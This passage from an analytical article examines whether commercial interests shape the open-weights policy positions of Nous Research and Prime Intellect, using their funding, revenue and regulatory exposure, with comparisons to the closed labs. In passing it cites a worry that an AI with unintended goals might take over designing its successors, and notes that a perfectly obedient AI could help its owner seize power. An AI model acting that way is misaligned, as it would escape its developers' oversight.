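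| October 2026 | Nous Research | $90 million | Robot Ventures, by a July report | $1.5 billion, reported |

In July 2025, Kryś and colleagues estimated that all the startups working on decentralized training had together raised about $145 million. The two labs raised $220 million in 2026 alone, after shifting toward selling agents and computing.

The two valuations of Nous are hard to compare. Paradigm's was a token valuation, which prices all the units of a cryptocurrency that a company might issue rather than the company's shares. At that price, $50 million would buy 5 percent of the tokens. Schwartz got the figure from an anonymous source, and co-founder Karan Malhotra told him that Nous had not decided whether to create a token or pay contributors in Solana's existing currency. The $1.5 billion figure for 2026 comes from The Wall Street Journal, and Dina notes that Nous gave no valuation.

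Prime Intellect reports more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue, a full-year figure projected from a recent period's sales. That is revenue before expenses, and the company has to pay for much of the computing it sells. When Nous announced its 2026 funding round, it said people had cloned Hermes Agent more than 24 million times and estimated that the program accounts for about 2.5 percent of all the text that AI models process worldwide.

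Nvidia invested in both Prime Intellect and Nous in 2026. The research firm Sacra also lists Nvidia as a customer of Prime Intellect, which rents out Nvidia's chips. Intel and Dell invested in Prime Intellect too, while Samsung and Microsoft's venture fund backed Nous. Dell Technologies Capital said that companies outside the leading labs had "rented access to models they couldn't improve", and that Prime Intellect's founders were ending that arrangement. A company that stops renting a closed model may need its own servers, which Dell sells.

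### How rules would affect their income

Prime Intellect charges customers to rent chips, train models and run them. A customer of its Lab service brings a model, tasks and a way to score the results, and Lab uses reinforcement learning to improve the model. This works only if the customer can get the model's weights, so a ban on open weights would remove most of the models that customers could train.

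Nous Research gives Hermes Agent away and sells access to models through a billing platform called Nous Portal. It has promoted on its website a model from the Chinese company Tencent, offered free on the Portal for two weeks. A ban on Chinese models would remove some of the Portal's cheapest options. But Hermes Agent also runs closed models, so Nous depends less on open weights than it did when its own models were its main product.

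Both labs also save a lot of money by starting from models that other companies give away. By Meta's figures, training Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million chip-hours. At $2 to $3 an hour, that would cost about $62 million to $93 million, which is more than Nous raised from Paradigm. The labs may also benefit from other companies' outputs. Anthropic told a US Senate committee in June 2026 that Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation attack against it. If Alibaba used the results to train the Qwen models that Nous builds on, Nous has benefited indirectly from Anthropic's work without paying for it.

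Rules on decentralized training could affect the value of a token for Nous's Psyche network. People would have more reason to want the token if the network attracted many computers, and less if contributors risked legal liability for what it trained. Prime Intellect had a similar financial interest when it planned to let contributors earn tradable stakes in models.

| Rule | Likely effect on the labs' income |
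|---|---|
| Ban on open weights | Severe for Prime Intellect's training service, less so for Nous |
| Ban on Chinese models | Fewer cheap models to build on or offer to customers |
| Crackdown on distillation | Probably weaker open models to start from |
| Identity checks on people who rent chips | Extra costs for Prime Intellect's marketplace |
| Liability for contributors to decentralized training | Fewer contributors and a less valuable token |
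| Safety duties above 10²⁶ FLOP | Little direct cost, and possibly an advantage over larger rivals |

Self-interest is a poor explanation for Vincent Weisser's opposition to compute thresholds. The thresholds exempt his company, Prime Intellect, and burden its competitors, so a purely selfish chief executive might ask for stricter ones. He does have an indirect interest in opposing them, because a threshold could discourage Meta or another large developer from publishing a model that Prime Intellect could use. His view that closed models should face stricter rules than open ones matches his company's interests much more closely.

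### Who has made the charge

Few prominent critics seem to have accused Nous or Prime Intellect of self-interest by name. Zvi Mowshowitz has written at length about the motives of companies that promote open weights, and Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, now campaigns against building superintelligence, but neither they nor the main campaigners for a pause appear to have singled out these labs.

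These critics sometimes attack startups by name. In April 2025, Clark reported that people in AI safety had condemned Mechanize, a new company that wanted to automate the whole economy. Holly Elmore, who leads a pause campaign, called one of its founders a traitor. The same issue of Clark's newsletter covers the start of INTELLECT-2's training, which Clark thought could lead to "loose federations of organizations" pooling their computers to build advanced AI. Clark works for Anthropic, a competitor, but he did not question Prime Intellect's motives. Critics may have ignored the decentralized labs because their models were too weak to worry about. Mechanize also drew particular anger because many of its staff came from Epoch, a research group that safety advocates had trusted.

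The closest thing to a direct challenge involves a similar company, the open-source AI company Sentient. On *Doom Debates*, Liron Shapira argued with Sentient co-founder Himanshu Tyagi over whether publishing the most advanced AI is reckless. The episode's title, *This $85M-Backed Founder Claims Open Source AGI is Safe* (2025), draws attention to Tyagi's funding, and Shapira asked how he had raised it. Founders Fund led that investment as well as Prime Intellect's February 2025 round.

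Critics have said much more about the coalition behind the July 2026 letter on open weights, which both labs eventually signed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) notes that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. All the model developers among them already published weights. The article also explains that Nvidia gains from open models because the businesses and smaller cloud companies that run them have no chips of their own and usually buy Nvidia's, while Google and Amazon can run closed models on chips they designed themselves.

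In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, called the companies behind the letter "amoral profit-maximizing businesses" that wanted to commoditize their complements. A complement is something customers buy alongside a company's product, so if AI models become cheap, customers have more money left for chips and cloud services. He also quoted David Manheim, who thought the signatories resembled "a cartel of incentive-aligned firms" more than people taking a moral stand.

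OpenAI and Google later signed the letter, although they sell closed models. This only slightly weakens the claim that a company's products determine its position. According to Techdirt (2026), they signed after their absence had become the main story. Mowshowitz took their signatures as proof that the letter committed nobody to anything.

Some of this criticism applies less well to Nous and Prime Intellect. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, joked that he looked forward to Nvidia open-sourcing its own software now that its chief executive believed in openness. Nous and Prime Intellect could answer that Nous's Hermes Agent and Prime Intellect's main training tools are already open source. Mowshowitz also thinks most supporters of open weights don't expect AI to become much more capable than it is now. Weisser and Jeffrey Quesnelle predicted superhuman AI, so their case for openness cannot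 rest on that assumption.

### The same charge against the closed labs

Nous Research made a version of this charge first, in its 2024 essay. It wrote that many critics of open source benefit personally when others have less freedom, and may not realize that this biases their reasoning. It defined regulatory capture as the tendency of industry leaders to influence rules in ways that keep competitors out, whether or not anyone intends it. Nous thought this explained some of the industry's concern about safety.

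According to the same paragraph, distributed training threatens the partnerships between data centers and "centralised AI monopolies", and opens new markets by letting groups combine their computers. Nous was building a network to do this, so it had a commercial interest of its own. If interests can bias people without their knowing it, as Nous argued, they can bias Nous's staff too.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

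Mike Masnick of Techdirt criticized Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted both mandatory safety tests and a crackdown on distillation. Masnick argued that a test would find a dangerous ability however the model had acquired it, so the crackdown "adds nothing on safety" and only hurts cheaper competitors. He also warned that mandatory testing could turn into expensive paperwork that only the largest companies can afford.

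His argument about distillation overlooks Amodei's stated reason for the crackdown, his fear that distillation helps the Chinese government get powerful AI despite having fewer chips. An American testing law would not stop that government from using a model privately. Someone who shares this fear has a security reason to limit distillation, although Anthropic would also profit. Masnick's warning about paperwork is more persuasive, and lawmakers could address it by keeping the tests cheap and exempting weaker models, as Amodei proposes.

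Anthropic denied that it wanted to ban open weights to protect its business, and Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese models supports the denial. Mowshowitz replied to people who see regulatory capture everywhere that most proposals to slow AI or require safety checks burden only the leading companies, which would be an odd way for those companies to keep competitors out.

Not all closed labs lobby for more regulation, either. Mowshowitz says that Leading the Future, a well-funded lobbying group that campaigns against people it calls "doomers", mainly represents OpenAI and Marc Andreessen's venture firm. If he is right, OpenAI has helped pay for opposition to the kind of rules that Nous suspects closed labs want.

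### What an interest proves

Knowing why someone makes an argument does not tell you whether it is correct. An AI that obeys its owner perfectly could help that owner seize power, whether Nous or a philosopher with no investments says so. Anyone can examine that reasoning, just as other researchers can check Prime Intellect's technical work by downloading the models and testing them.

Interests matter when people have to take someone's word for something, because a claim is weak evidence if the person would have made it anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that you think a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe to release. Its developer wants to release it, and would call it safe 95 percent of the time if it were safe and 90 percent of the time if it weren't. The developer's assurance should raise your estimate that the model is safe only from 50 to about 51 percent. Approval from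 an independent tester who approves 80 percent of safe models and 20 percent of unsafe ones would raise it to 80 percent.

Readers have to take several of the labs' claims on trust. Weisser gave no data for his claim that few people would misuse AI, and did not name the AI policy funders who he said regretted their donations. Neither lab has published tests of whether its main language models could help with a serious attack. A company that sells open models has little commercial reason to look for such dangers, so its interests can affect what it investigates as well as what it says.

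People deserve more trust when they speak against their own interests. Malhotra told Schwartz that crypto leaves "a lot of room for grift", and Quesnelle said nobody could simply unplug a superintelligence. Neither remark would help sell Nous's products. Amodei's opposition to banning Chinese models is credible for the same reason. His claims about the harm from distillation need more independent support.

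Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist who supports open models, writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that academics cheer for open models because their research, including his own, depends on them. He still accepts that the security concerns have some merit, comparing closed models to a pistol locked in a cabinet instead of lying on a table. This concession is more informative than his support for open models, which his job would lead you to expect.

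### Whether the views came before the money

People who held a view before anyone paid them for it are more likely to be sincere. Nous does fairly well by this standard. Its founders came together as volunteers in 2022 and were releasing open models before the company's first known investment, in January 2024, so their commitment to openness clearly predates the funding. Malhotra also said that they had hesitated to use a blockchain until their research on distributed training convinced them it was necessary. But the essay with Nous's arguments about extinction and regulation appeared in the second half of 2024, after investors had put in millions, so the views on catastrophic risk may or may not predate the funding.

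Prime Intellect's April 2024 launch statement contained both its political message, a promise of shared ownership, and its business plan, a "Masterplan" whose first step was a platform for renting chips. Weisser's interest in decentralization predates the launch. He had already co-founded VitaDAO, and Vitalik Buterin thanked him for comments on the original d/acc essay five months before the company announced its first funding.

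Money can give a view influence even if founders held that view before they were funded. Crypto investors look for founders who already distrust central control, and founders who want stricter control of AI are less likely to get their funding. Everyone involved could be sincere, and well-funded startups would still express the views that investors liked.

The closed labs pass this test about as well. In 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic, Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on preventing AI accidents. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders were already worried about superhuman AI.

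### Whether the views changed with the business

Prime Intellect's view of who should own AI has changed along with its customers. In early 2025, The Cognitive Revolution described the company's business as a foundation for open-source development and a computing marketplace, and said it also planned a network for collective ownership. By July 2026, the company was telling businesses that training their own models is how they "build a compounding moat". A moat is an advantage that competitors cannot copy, which is close to the opposite of collective ownership. Throughout, the company has opposed control of advanced AI by a few labs.

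Prime Intellect's attitude to Chinese models has also shifted. In May 2025 it was positioning itself as a Western alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek, according to TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches INTELLECT-2, a 32B reasoning model trained across the globe* (2025). Six months later it released INTELLECT-3, which it had built on a Chinese model. That was probably the cheapest way to get a strong result, and it gave the company a new reason to oppose restrictions on Chinese models.

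Nous Research has been more consistent about concentrated power. Its 2024 essay and its current mission statement both call, in almost identical words, for giving AI to many people instead of a privileged few. Between the two, the company went from releasing models to building a crypto training network, and then to selling an agent to businesses.

Nous did change other parts of its message. It stopped promising "unrestricted" use of its models and signed a letter acknowledging that open weights have risks. It once complained about models that impose someone else's morality, but in 2026 it trained a Chinese model to reinforce Western values. These changes may reassure business customers. But AI had also become much more capable by then, which is a good reason to take its risks more seriously, so the timing alone cannot show why Nous changed.

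OpenAI has changed at least as much. It started by promising to share its research, then kept its best models closed, and later signed the letter on open weights. In 2023, Sam Altman proposed licenses for the most capable models. In July 2026, as Mowshowitz recorded, he told reporters he was open to mandatory testing before release, but that the "right version matters a lot".

### Whether anyone has paid a price

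The best evidence of sacrifice at either lab is that the volunteers who became Nous gave up their time when they had no investors to please. Since then, openness has brought the companies benefits that offset some of what it costs them. Anyone can copy Hermes Agent and sell a competing version, but Nous also found millions of users by giving it away. Prime Intellect publishes training tools that its competitors can use, but Sacra notes in its profile of the company that free tools also lead developers to its paid services. Training INTELLECT-2 cost roughly $100,000, a modest price for the publicity. METAGENE-1, the company's model for detecting pathogens, cost even less, so it is only weak evidence that Weisser would put defense ahead of profit.

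At the closed labs, individuals have given up more than companies have. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly about extinction. More than a thousand employees of the leading labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which could eventually slow their employers' growth. According to Fortune (2026), they worried especially that an AI whose goals differed from what its developers intended might take over the design of its successors. But the letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so the employees gave up little by signing it.

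Demanding that every sincere person make a sacrifice alone would be unfair, because a company that slows down by itself may lose to a less careful one. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, wrote that lab employees who dream of a global pause should quit or accept that they are hypocrites. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, replied that by this logic anyone who wants world peace should disarm first.

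Nous and Prime Intellect could each make a sacrifice that would benefit rivals very little. Either could publish the results of a test for dangerous abilities before its next release, or support a law requiring such tests of its own models once they became capable enough. Neither company appears to have taken either step, and neither is known to have withheld a language model because of what it might help someone do.
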